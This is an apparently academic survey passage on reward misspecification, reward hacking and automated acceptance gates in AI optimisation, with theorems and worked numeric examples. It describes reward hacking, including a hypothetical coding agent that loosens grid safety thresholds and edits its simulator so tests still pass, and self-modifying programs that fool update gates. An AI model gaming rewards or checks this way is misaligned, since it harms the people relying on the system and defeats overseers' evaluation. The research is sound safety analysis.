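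The error does not have to be large, either. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a language-model judge that scores good outputs accurately but scores rare bad ones slightly higher. The true value is 0 for good outputs and −1 for bad ones. Best-of-n selection therefore returns a bad output whenever the n draws include one. If 1 per cent of ordinary outputs are bad, this happens about 10 per cent of the time with 10 draws, 63 per cent with 100 and almost always with 1,000.

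Checking the judge on ordinary outputs is an inefficient way to find this error. A sample of 100 contains no bad output 37 per cent of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues also consider a case with many distinct bad outputs, in which an expert label corrects the judge only on the labelled output. With 1,000 bad outputs and strong optimisation, their theorem implies that the optimised model would very probably still produce mostly bad outputs after experts had labelled 180,000 ordinary ones. About 20,000 labels would suffice if the sample came from a distribution tilted towards the outputs that optimisation might favour. Designing that distribution requires an assumption about how far the judge can be from the true reward, and they say people typically cannot verify that assumption.

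Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance when more optimisation will become harmful, and that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. The examples above support the first claim for anyone who can study only typical outputs. The second claim goes further than the theorems, which assume a particular dependence between error and quality but give no reason to think it is common.

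### Why a KL penalty does not repair heavy tails

Developers often train a language model to score well on a learned reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To limit the effect of errors in the reward, they subtract a penalty proportional to the trained model's KL divergence from the reference policy, the model they started with. They hope that a model close to the original will produce outputs for which the reward is accurate.

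Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy stays within the limit and has an expected score above the target. The proof moves a small probability, c/t, to outputs that score above t. This adds at least about c to the expected score. The resulting KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the original probability of scoring above t. For a heavy-tailed score, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases.

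Suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability t⁻³. A new policy could produce outputs scoring above one million with probability 1 in 100,000 and otherwise behave as before. Its expected score would rise by about 15, while its KL divergence from the reference policy would be roughly 0.0003 nats. If scores were normal with variance 1, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

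True quality, meanwhile, barely changes. If G is standard normal under the reference policy, shifting its mean by d requires a KL divergence of at least d²/2 nats, so a limit of 0.0003 nats permits a shift of at most about 0.024. A larger penalty weight doesn't help, because the score can be arbitrarily high while the penalty and the gain in quality are both close to zero. This part of the argument requires quality to be light-tailed, but it doesn't require quality to be independent of the error.

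These results show that such a policy exists, but training might not find it. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also prove that the best policy's expected quality grows without limit as the penalty weight shrinks towards zero, provided that error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, the score is continuously distributed, and quality has no upper limit.

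To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with Starling. The score distributions looked roughly normal, except that Starling's was ambiguous on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. If a policy used the best of these sequences 1 per cent of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, while its KL divergence from the original policy would exceed 13 nats.

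This is evidence against heavy tails in two older models, but it is not strong. A sample of 16,000 gives little information about events with a probability of one in a million, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The tests also measured the tail of the reward, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error, and they did not address dependence. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence explains why other researchers have seen true reward fall under strong optimisation even though reward models appear light-tailed.

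### Resampling against an imperfect checker

Programmers often have a score with only two values, pass and fail. They can ask a language model for one solution after another until one passes the tests. Suppose a share p of its solutions is correct, and the tests pass every correct solution and a share f of the wrong ones. Each draw then produces a correct pass with probability p and a wrong pass with probability (1 − p)f. The probability that an accepted solution is correct is

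p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of draws does not appear in the formula. With p = 0.2 and f = 0.05, accepted solutions are correct 83 per cent of the time, however many draws are made. Ten draws produce an accepted solution about 94 per cent of the time, and unlimited draws always produce one. For 99 per cent of accepted solutions to be correct with this model, the tests would have to pass no more than about one in 400 wrong solutions. With the original tests, a weaker model with p = 0.02 would reach only 29 per cent.

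Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to decide whether an accepted solution was correct. Weaker models produced more false positives (wrong solutions that passed the original tests). Several weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited draws. The real ceilings may be lower, because they counted any solution that passed the larger suite as correct.

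Across many tasks, the share of accepted solutions that are correct can fall as the number of attempts rises. Suppose the chance that an attempt is correct (p) is 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.01 on the other half, and the chance that an incorrect solution is accepted (f) is 0.05. After one attempt per task, 94 per cent of accepted solutions are correct, because nearly all of them are for easy tasks. With unlimited attempts, every task has an accepted solution, but only 58 per cent are correct. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern, although false positives increased steeply for some models and gradually for others.

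They then assigned a benefit of 1 to a correct solution and a penalty to a false positive. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. If the penalty is high enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits how far selection can depart from a source that people already trust. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the agent starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution.

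The guarantee follows from one inequality. If the base distribution chooses action a with probability D(a), the quantiliser chooses it with probability at most D(a)/q. For any harm h(a) that is never negative,

expected harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

With q = 0.01, a base harm of 0.001 can rise to at most 0.1, and an accident with a base probability of one in a million can rise to at most one in 10,000. The bound does not depend on assumptions about the tail of the error or how the error relates to quality. Best-of-n selection has a similar bound with n in place of 1/q, since n draws make any outcome at most n times as likely, but this bound weakens with every extra draw. A KL penalty does not cap how much more likely an outcome can become, because it averages the logarithm of the change in probability. In the KL example, outputs scoring above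 one million became 10 trillion times as likely.

The bound can be tight. In the example with the overrated bad outputs, those outputs make up 1 per cent of the base distribution and have the highest scores. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks a bad output 10 per cent of the time, and with q = 0.01 it always picks one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns about this kind of setting, describing q as a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it, until the quantiliser fails, possibly suddenly. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected harm.

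Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that an average over the base distribution can hide serious harms. Suppose true quality is the score plus an unscored part, which averages at least −k under the base distribution and never exceeds c. A quantiliser that samples from the top-scoring fraction q of that distribution then has an expected quality of at least its expected score minus [k + (1 − q)c]/q. With q = 0.01, k = 0.001 and c = 0, the deduction is 0.1. With c = 1, it is about 99, because unscored benefits may have offset serious harms in the average, and selection can remove those benefits but keep the harms. Carey restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better worst-case guarantee under these assumptions. If the unscored part has no upper limit, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee.

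The same inequality limits good outcomes. With q = 0.01, a brilliant solution that the base distribution produces once in a million tries will appear at most once in 10,000. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues similarly that a language model that imitates people is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. In the normal model with σ = 1, the same quantiliser achieves an expected quality of 1.88, while the highest-scoring of a million candidates would average 3.44. Someone who knew the error was normal and independent would give up that difference and get no benefit in return.

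Repeated choices weaken the protection. MIRI notes that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. If an agent quantilises each of two successive choices with q = 0.01, a harmful pair of actions can become up to 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

Carey tested quantilisers on the simulated tasks of driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. In all three, an agent that maximised the proxy score did badly on the true score, and the quantilisers did better. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The theorem's conditions held only for pinball, where the agents learned from 380 recorded games, the top 1 per cent of which is about four games.

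## Optimising a misspecified reward function

Best-of-n selection and quantilisers choose among the outputs of a fixed source. Reinforcement learning changes the source by adjusting an agent's policy to raise its expected return (the discounted total reward J of the policy-improvement theorems). The designer wants to use the true reward, which captures everything that matters, but has to write or learn a proxy reward. Each policy then has a true return that nobody observes, as well as the proxy return that training raises.

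A policy's occupancy measure lists the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that the achievable occupancy measures form a convex region with flat faces, and that the return under any reward function is linear on that region. Most of the results below follow from this geometry.

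### Unhackable pairs of rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy comes close to satisfying the bridge premise, because the true return never falls when the proxy return rises.

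If the set contains every stochastic policy, the only unhackable pairs of rewards are trivial pairs, where one reward gives every policy the same return, and equivalent pairs, where both rewards rank all policies in the same order. For any other pair, some direction in the region of occupancy measures raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. A policy that gives every action some probability lies in the interior of the region, so a small step from it in that direction leads to another achievable policy.

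A proxy reward can be hackable even if it ranks every action in the same order as the true reward. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among actions a, b and c, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and proxy rewards of 3, 1 and 0. Always choosing b has a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 1. Tossing a coin between a and c has an expected return of 1.5 under both rewards. Switching from b to the coin toss therefore raises the expected proxy return by 0.5 and lowers the expected true return by 0.5.

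If the agent must always choose the same action, there are only three policies and the pair is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for finite sets of policies. Some of these pairs are not equivalent. For example, a proxy that gives the three actions 1, 1 and 0 treats a and b as equal, but no switch between policies raises the proxy while lowering the true return. A gate that only requires the proxy not to fall would still accept a switch from a to b, which lowers the true return from 3 to 2. The gate would have to require a strict increase to rule this out.

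When a neural network draws its actions at random, training moves through a continuum of policies, so the finite result does not help. The result could apply to a team choosing among ten finished versions, but the team would have to know that the proxy never reverses their true order, and that order is what the team is trying to find out.

### Attributes that the reward omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the case where true utility depends on several attributes but the proxy includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, an optimiser can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes. Neth's example of happiness and beauty works in the same way.

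The harm from optimising a proxy that omits an attribute depends on how much utility is lost with the last units of that attribute. Suppose x and y share a budget of 10, true utility is ln x + ln y, and the proxy is x. Starting from x = 2 and y = 8, increasing x raises utility from 2.77 to 3.22 at the even split. Utility then falls to about 0 at y = 0.1 and −4.6 at y = 0.001, with no lower limit as y approaches 0. If utility were √x + √y instead, it would start at 4.24 and end at 3.16 when y = 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give necessary and sufficient conditions for the loss to be unlimited.

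They also describe two changes that can lead to better outcomes. One is to make the reward depend on the full state of the world, for instance by penalising any change in the attributes it otherwise leaves out. Suppose the run starts at x = 2 and y = 3, with half the budget unspent. If y must stay at 3, x can rise to 7 and logarithmic utility rises from 1.79 to 3.04. This requires measuring y, but not knowing how much it is worth. The other change is to let people revise the proxy as optimisation proceeds, so that they can add y to the reward before y has fallen far.

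Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this kind of revision. After each round of training, a judge compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and the algorithm learns a correction to the proxy. When the judge's preference contradicts the proxy's ranking, the correction is biased towards lowering the reward for the worse behaviour rather than raising it for the better one. They prove a bound on the cumulative regret of a variant of the algorithm, meaning its total shortfall from the best policy's true return. The bound applies to small problems in which the true return is a linear function of known features, so those features have to include everything that affects it. In their experiments, a simulated judge based its preferences on the true reward, so the results do not cover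 people's systematic mistakes.

### The angle between the proxy and the true reward

A proxy is usually related to the true reward but not equivalent to it. Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two reward functions as an angle. They treat each function as a vector with one number for each state-action pair, remove the part that cannot affect comparisons between policies, and take the angle between the remaining vectors. At 0 degrees, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

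Training typically starts from a random policy, inside the region of achievable occupancy measures, and moves roughly in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Suppose the proxy and true reward vectors both have length 1 and the angle between them is 30 degrees. Each unit of movement in that direction then adds 1 to the proxy return and cos 30° = 0.87 to the true return. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the region, for instance because the probability of some action has fallen to zero, and must continue along that face.

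If the new direction is 70 degrees from the proxy, the proxy return still rises, by cos 70° = 0.34 per unit. But the true reward could now be anywhere from 40 to 100 degrees from the new direction, so the true return could do anything from rising by 0.77 per unit to falling by 0.17. Each additional face turns the path further from the proxy, so a fall in true return becomes more likely as training continues. This explains why true return often rises first and falls later.

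To find out how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true return, Karwowski and colleagues optimised randomly generated proxies in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 cases. This percentage is for random rewards and does not directly apply to proxies that people design, which may be closer to the true reward but used in much larger environments.

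Their stopping rule prevents the fall if someone knows an upper limit θ on the angle. Training continues only while

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) ≥ sin θ × (length of the proxy vector),

where distance is measured between occupancy measures. The left-hand side, divided by the length of the proxy vector, is the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy. The condition therefore requires that angle to be at most 90° − θ. The true reward is at most θ further away, so the step is within 90 degrees of it and cannot lower the true return. With θ = 30°, the threshold is 0.5, so training continues through the first stretch and stops at the face.

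The condition applies to any two policies, so an acceptance gate could use it too. The gate would require a larger proxy gain for a larger change in behaviour. If θ = 0, the condition reduces to the ordinary rule that the proxy must not fall. The guarantee also holds over any number of accepted changes, since none of them lowers the true return.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops when any true reward within the angle could start to fall, even if most would keep rising. In the example, it might give up a gain of 0.77 per unit to avoid a possible loss of 0.17. If the true angle exceeds θ, the guarantee fails, and in the worst case the result is as bad as optimising without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true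 reward. The occupancy measures are hard to estimate in large environments.

### Correlation under a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note that designers usually choose a proxy with some ordinary behaviour in mind, and that the proxy tracks what they want under that behaviour. In a traffic simulation, higher average speed is correlated with shorter journeys as long as people drive normally. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained a few automated cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked a motorway on-ramp. Traffic on the motorway moved freely, while the drivers behind them on the ramp waited indefinitely.

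They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. This definition excludes optimised policies that are mediocre but no worse than the reference policy, and proxies that were unrelated to the true reward from the start.

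The size of the change in behaviour again determines what anyone can guarantee. Let w be the ratio of the new policy's visits to the reference policy's visits for a state and action. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the reference policy's visits. Let p be the gain in proxy return, in standard deviations of the proxy reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true return, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

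(1/r) × [p − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace this with a sharper bound:

r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

The sharper bound has a short proof. After rescaling both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the true reward equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder u that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The new policy raises the average proxy by p, which accounts for p² of the total change χ². The rest of the change can lower the average of u by at most √(χ² − p²). For some true reward with correlation r, the average of u falls by exactly this amount, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions.

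For r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of p = 1, the bounds are:

| χ² divergence | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Liu and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −0.43 | −0.40 |

The same proxy gain guarantees an improvement in the first row and allows a loss in the second. Both bounds reach zero when p² = (1 − r²)χ², which here means χ² = 2.78. So either both bounds rule out a loss or neither does, and they differ only on how large the gain or loss could be. The condition for reaching zero is the same as Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, with r as the cosine of the angle and each state and action weighted by how often the reference policy visits it.

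A quantiliser gives a sense of how quickly the guarantee runs out. Keeping the top-scoring fraction q of a reference policy's actions gives χ² = 1/q − 1. Suppose the proxy has a normal distribution and r = 0.8:

| Fraction kept | Proxy gain p | χ² | Lowest possible true gain | True gain if both rewards are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 4 | 0.26 | 1.12 |
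| 10% | 1.75 | 9 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 99 | −3.62 | 2.13 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the guarantee covers selecting the top fifth but not the top tenth. The last column shows how conservative the guarantee can be. A correlation alone doesn't rule out a true reward that drops sharply wherever the proxy is highest, and someone with reason to rule that out could select a much smaller top fraction.

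A χ² limit also handles the heavy-tailed example, in which a policy reached an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence. That policy's χ² divergence would be about 100 million, so neither bound would guarantee anything.

The divergence has to cover the states the agent reaches as well as its action probabilities. Suppose that at every step, the reference policy has a 1 per cent chance of permanently leaving a good state for a bad one, and a new policy has a 2 per cent chance. In the good state, the KL divergence between their action probabilities is only about 0.004 nats. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted share of time in the good state falls from 50 per cent to 34 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no fixed penalty on the divergence between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment. Trust-region guarantees avoid this problem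 with a penalty that grows steeply as the discount factor approaches 1. If a language model's whole response counts as one action, the two kinds of divergence are the same.

Their experiments fit the theory. In a simulation of insulin dosing, where the proxy emphasised the cost of insulin and the true reward measured the patient's health, the reference policy scored −72.6 (in thousands). Optimising the proxy without a penalty gave −599. With the penalty weight chosen to give the highest true reward, a χ² penalty on action probabilities gave −74.8, no better than the reference, and one on state and action visits gave −47.6. As Liu and colleagues point out, a real designer could not choose the weight this way, because the true reward would not be observable. In the language-model experiment, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues found an optimiser could also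 exploit.

Applying the bound requires both r and χ². Scoring a sample of ordinary behaviour on both rewards gives an estimate of r, and this is much easier than checking an error bound for every version a search might find. Rare disasters can still distort the estimate. A state that occurs one time in a million, with a true reward 1,000 standard deviations below the mean, could account for all of the true reward's variance, yet a sample of 100,000 would miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

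The χ² divergence is harder to estimate because it depends most on states that the reference policy rarely visits. If the new policy reaches a state that the reference policy never visits, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method reached such states because the network that estimated the visit ratios had too little training. Training that network for longer greatly reduced the problem. In two environments they detected no such states, but could not tell whether there were none or the network had failed to detect them.

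Liu and colleagues then trained policies directly against the worst true reward with a given correlation r with the proxy. These policies had better worst-case returns than those from the earlier method, but the worst case was calculated using the same r as in training. Liu and colleagues report that there is no principled way to choose r, and they picked values between 0.3 and 0.9 by trying several and comparing worst-case returns. The results are therefore evidence that the optimisation works, but they provide little evidence about whether the true reward has the assumed correlation.

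Even with the right r, the bound may not guarantee any improvement. For every r below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both the proxy and the true return, but the bound never exceeds zero. A designer who insisted on a positive bound would have to keep the reference policy. Like ESCROW's gate, the bound compares a new version with the reference, so the version can pass even when it is worse than its predecessor.

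### Learned rewards with low training error

When developers learn a reward from data, they usually check its average error on examples like those in the training set. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a low average error does not by itself bound the regret of the policy that maximises the learned reward.

Suppose a harmful action makes up 0.1 per cent of the data. The learned reward function assigns it a reward of 1, but its true reward is 0. Every other prediction is correct, and the best of the other actions has a reward of 0.9. The average error is 0.001, but the optimised policy always takes the harmful action, so its regret is 0.9.

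A guarantee is possible if the data cover everything the agent could do. If every state-action pair makes up at least a share d of the data and the average absolute error is δ, the regret (with returns averaged per step) is at most δ/d. This is because two policies' frequencies for any pair differ by at most 1, and 1 is at most 1/d times that pair's share of the data. In the example, the bound is 0.001/0.001 = 1, which excludes nothing. An average error of 0.0001 would limit the regret to 0.1.

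Fluri and colleagues show in general that, for a given data distribution, a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, some realistic distributions allow high regret. They find that similar problems remain when training penalises distance from a reference policy. For language models, the coverage condition is impractical to meet because a particular response of 100 tokens may have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less.

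### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to convey about the true reward to make a proxy safe for a very capable agent. Their proxies reward outcomes, regardless of the actions that produced them. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes, and an incompetent agent could not have made either change.

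Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information, in bits, that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ D(V, b) / a.

V is the average true reward that counts as safe. The number b is the mean true reward plus half its standard deviation, and it reflects how well an agent would do by maximising a reward function unrelated to the true one. D(V, b) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability b. The number a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome.

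The division by *a* reflects that the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be achievable. The agent takes the highest-ranked outcome it can reach. If each outcome is achievable in only one environment in a million, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first among the achievable ones in about a million different situations.

With V = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is roughly the text of a short novel and far from prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers, because fully describing one outcome might take terabytes and the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But for D(V, b) alone to reach a terabyte with V = 0.5, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. So their practical conclusion depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare among those an agent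 with an arbitrary goal would produce.

The theorem depends even more on an assumption about generalisation, which is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one blackout is bad therefore gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward inside each group and independent rewards across groups. In this version, a is the probability of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that a could remain tiny, assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all unachievable.

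That assumption seems doubtful for broad groups. A group such as "the grid runs normally and its protections are intact" contains a vast number of outcomes, and a capable agent could almost always reach at least one. The probability a would then be close to 1 and, with the same V and b, the bound would fall to a few bits. A lower bound that small no longer rules out a simple and safe proxy, though it doesn't prove that any simple proxy is safe.

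Their positive result is about weaker optimisation. They start from the policies that do best without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, and let the agent shift probability towards those with a high proxy return, subject to a KL penalty. If there is a positive probability that some of these policies are better than others under the true reward, then for any information budget, however small, some proxy and some penalty weight give a better average result than the starting point.

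A small amount of optimisation helps because the true return initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy return and true return across the starting policies. Any proxy with a positive covariance therefore raises the true return at first. The same is true of any proxy within 90 degrees of the true reward during the first stretch of optimisation in Karwowski and colleagues' setting. The theorem shows only that a suitable amount of optimisation exists, not how much that is or how large the gain would be.

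### Errors that help training

Most of these theorems treat disagreement between the proxy and the true reward as a danger. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors speed up improvement in the true reward. They study policy gradient, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning, in a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest case, training raises the log-weight of an output at the rate

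(probability of the output) × (its reward − the current average reward).

A common mediocre answer can gain weight faster than a rare excellent one. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer (reward 1) with probability 0.01, a mediocre one (reward 0.6) with probability 0.30 and a bad one (reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.19. Each answer's log-weight grows at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This rate is 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.0081 for the excellent answer and 0.30 × 0.41 = 0.123 for the mediocre one, about 15 times as fast. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around such mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time.

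Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0. The average proxy reward is 0.01, so only the excellent answer gains weight. The error keeps the model from stalling at mediocre answers, but it slows early progress, because moving from bad answers to mediocre ones was a real improvement. In this example, the correct reward initially raises the true return about 50 times as fast as the erroneous one, so the error helps only if training continues for long enough.

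They also identify errors that make little difference, such as wrong rewards for outputs that the initial model almost never produces. The theorem covers a limited amount of training, so it does not contradict the results on strong selection, where rare overrated outputs did the most damage. For example, assume that the errors have size 1 and that outputs are represented by vectors of length 1. For the theorem to guarantee that the trained model is within 0.01 (in total variation distance) of the one that the true reward would have produced, the wrongly scored outputs must start with a total probability below about 9 × 10⁻⁷ for one unit of training time. For two units, the limit falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, so an error that is harmless in a short run can fall outside the guarantee in a longer one.

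The helpful errors underrate outputs, while the harmful ones overrate them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also link overrating to harm to explain why their repair method focuses on lowering rewards that are too high. Shang and colleagues also developed measures of reward-model quality that account for how much each error harms training. These measures typically predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

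A reward that helps training can be a bad choice for an acceptance gate. One example is the proxy that gives the mediocre answer 0. A version that gives mediocre answers 90 per cent of the time and bad ones otherwise has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 0.54. Another version that gives excellent answers 2 per cent of the time and bad ones otherwise has a proxy return and a true return of 0.02. A gate using this proxy would replace the first version with the second.

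## Automatic acceptance of updates over many rounds

An unlucky choice of candidate does limited damage if people choose once and then examine the result. In a self-improvement loop, nobody examines the result between choices. The current version of the system proposes a change to itself, and whichever version the gate keeps proposes the next one. In many recent systems, the language model stays fixed and the loop edits its harness, meaning the prompts, stored notes, tools and working rules around the model. If the gate wrongly accepts a change, that change stays in the system and later proposals build on it.

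### A program that no gate can judge correctly

Moser and colleagues' proof that no gate accepts exactly the real improvements turns on one awkward program. Their true score is simple. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1, and it scores 0 otherwise. The current program p stops and outputs 0, so it scores 0. The gate can be any program that reads p and a candidate and always returns a verdict. On the input 0, the candidate q does the following:

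1. It runs the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, so the gate has approved a change that improves nothing. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has turned down a real improvement. The first step requires q to have a copy of its own text, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

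The theorem shows that no gate can avoid both approving bad changes and missing good ones across all possible programs. Avoiding just one of these errors is easy, because a gate can reject everything or accept everything. A gate that requires a proof with each update also approves no bad changes, but it must miss infinitely many real improvements.

Moser and colleagues also rule out several ways around the result. If a gate tossed coins and erred with probability at most 1/3 on every pair of programs, an ordinary program could work through all the possible coin sequences and return the more likely verdict, which would make it a gate without errors. Hiding the gate's code may stop a proposer from writing q, but q still exists. Asking only for some improvement from a list of proposals doesn't help either, because the program that generates the list can include a candidate similar to q and fill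 the remaining places with copies of p.

They acknowledge that much of this is old. For a fixed current program, the theorem is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute. Their proof adds a concrete candidate whose behaviour depends on the gate's verdict. A real proposer could build such a candidate only if it had access to the gate or could predict its verdicts well, so the theorem shows little about how often ordinary proposals would fool a gate.

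Gates used in practice have time limits, which are enough to restore a guarantee. Suppose the bounded score is 1 only if a program outputs 1 within T steps, the gate checks at most B proposals, and the proposer has a fixed number of steps to produce each one. The gate can then run everything up to its limits and return the first candidate with a higher bounded score. Any candidate it returns improves the bounded score, and it always returns one if the B proposals include an improvement. The awkward program q no longer breaks the guarantee, because it has to run the gate inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

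### Six tasks and a time limit

Moser and colleagues' chain of harmful updates shows how far the bounded score and the true score can move apart, even when the gate works perfectly. With six tasks, the chain has four versions:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Time-limited score | Truly solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
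| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow task fast and drops another slow task. The gate measures a gain of one task each time and accepts the update. No adversary designed the updates to exploit the gate, and no program in the chain refers to the gate or to itself. Engineers who speed up software by dropping the hard cases would produce the same pattern.

A check for regressions on individual tasks would not have stopped the chain, because no task's score ever drops. A task that the system solves too slowly scores 0 under the time limit, and it still scores 0 after the system gives up on it.

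The score also becomes more accurate as quality falls. It starts six tasks too low and ends exactly right, so anyone who audited only the final version would find that the benchmark agreed with the truth on every task. Score minus quality ranges from −6 to 0, so after allowing for a constant offset, ε is 3 tasks. Since the score rises by 3 tasks, the uniform-error bound from the earlier theorems guarantees only that quality falls by no more than 3 tasks (3 − 2 × 3 = −3), and it falls by exactly 3.

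Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for routine rounds and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. With a limit longer than the slow tasks need, the measured number of solved tasks would fall from six to five after the first update. They do not establish how fast quality could drift if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these checks.

### Luck on a finite set of cases

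In the six-task example, the gate measures its score exactly. Most gates measure it on a sample of cases, so a greedy gate, which accepts any higher measured score, will sometimes accept a candidate that is worse but scored higher by chance.

Suppose a change repairs 4.5 per cent of cases and breaks 5.5 per cent, so the expected score falls by one point. On 200 fresh cases, the net number of repairs has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. The measured score therefore rises about 29 per cent of the time. If the two percentages are swapped, so that the expected score rises by one point, the measured score rises about 63 per cent of the time.

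The amount of harm depends on how many of the proposals are harmful. If half are, 31 per cent of the accepted updates are harmful. If nine in ten are, which is plausible once a system has used up the easy improvements, 80 per cent of the accepted updates are harmful. In that case the expected score falls by an average of about 0.6 points with each accepted update, even though every accepted update raised the measured score.

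Reusing the same cases makes this worse, because each verdict reveals information about them. Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions with fixed guesses and gets about 50 right. The proposer can't see the correct answers. In each round it flips the program's answer to a different question, and the gate keeps the flip only if the score rises. After 100 rounds, all 100 answers are correct, but the program would still get only about half of any new questions right.

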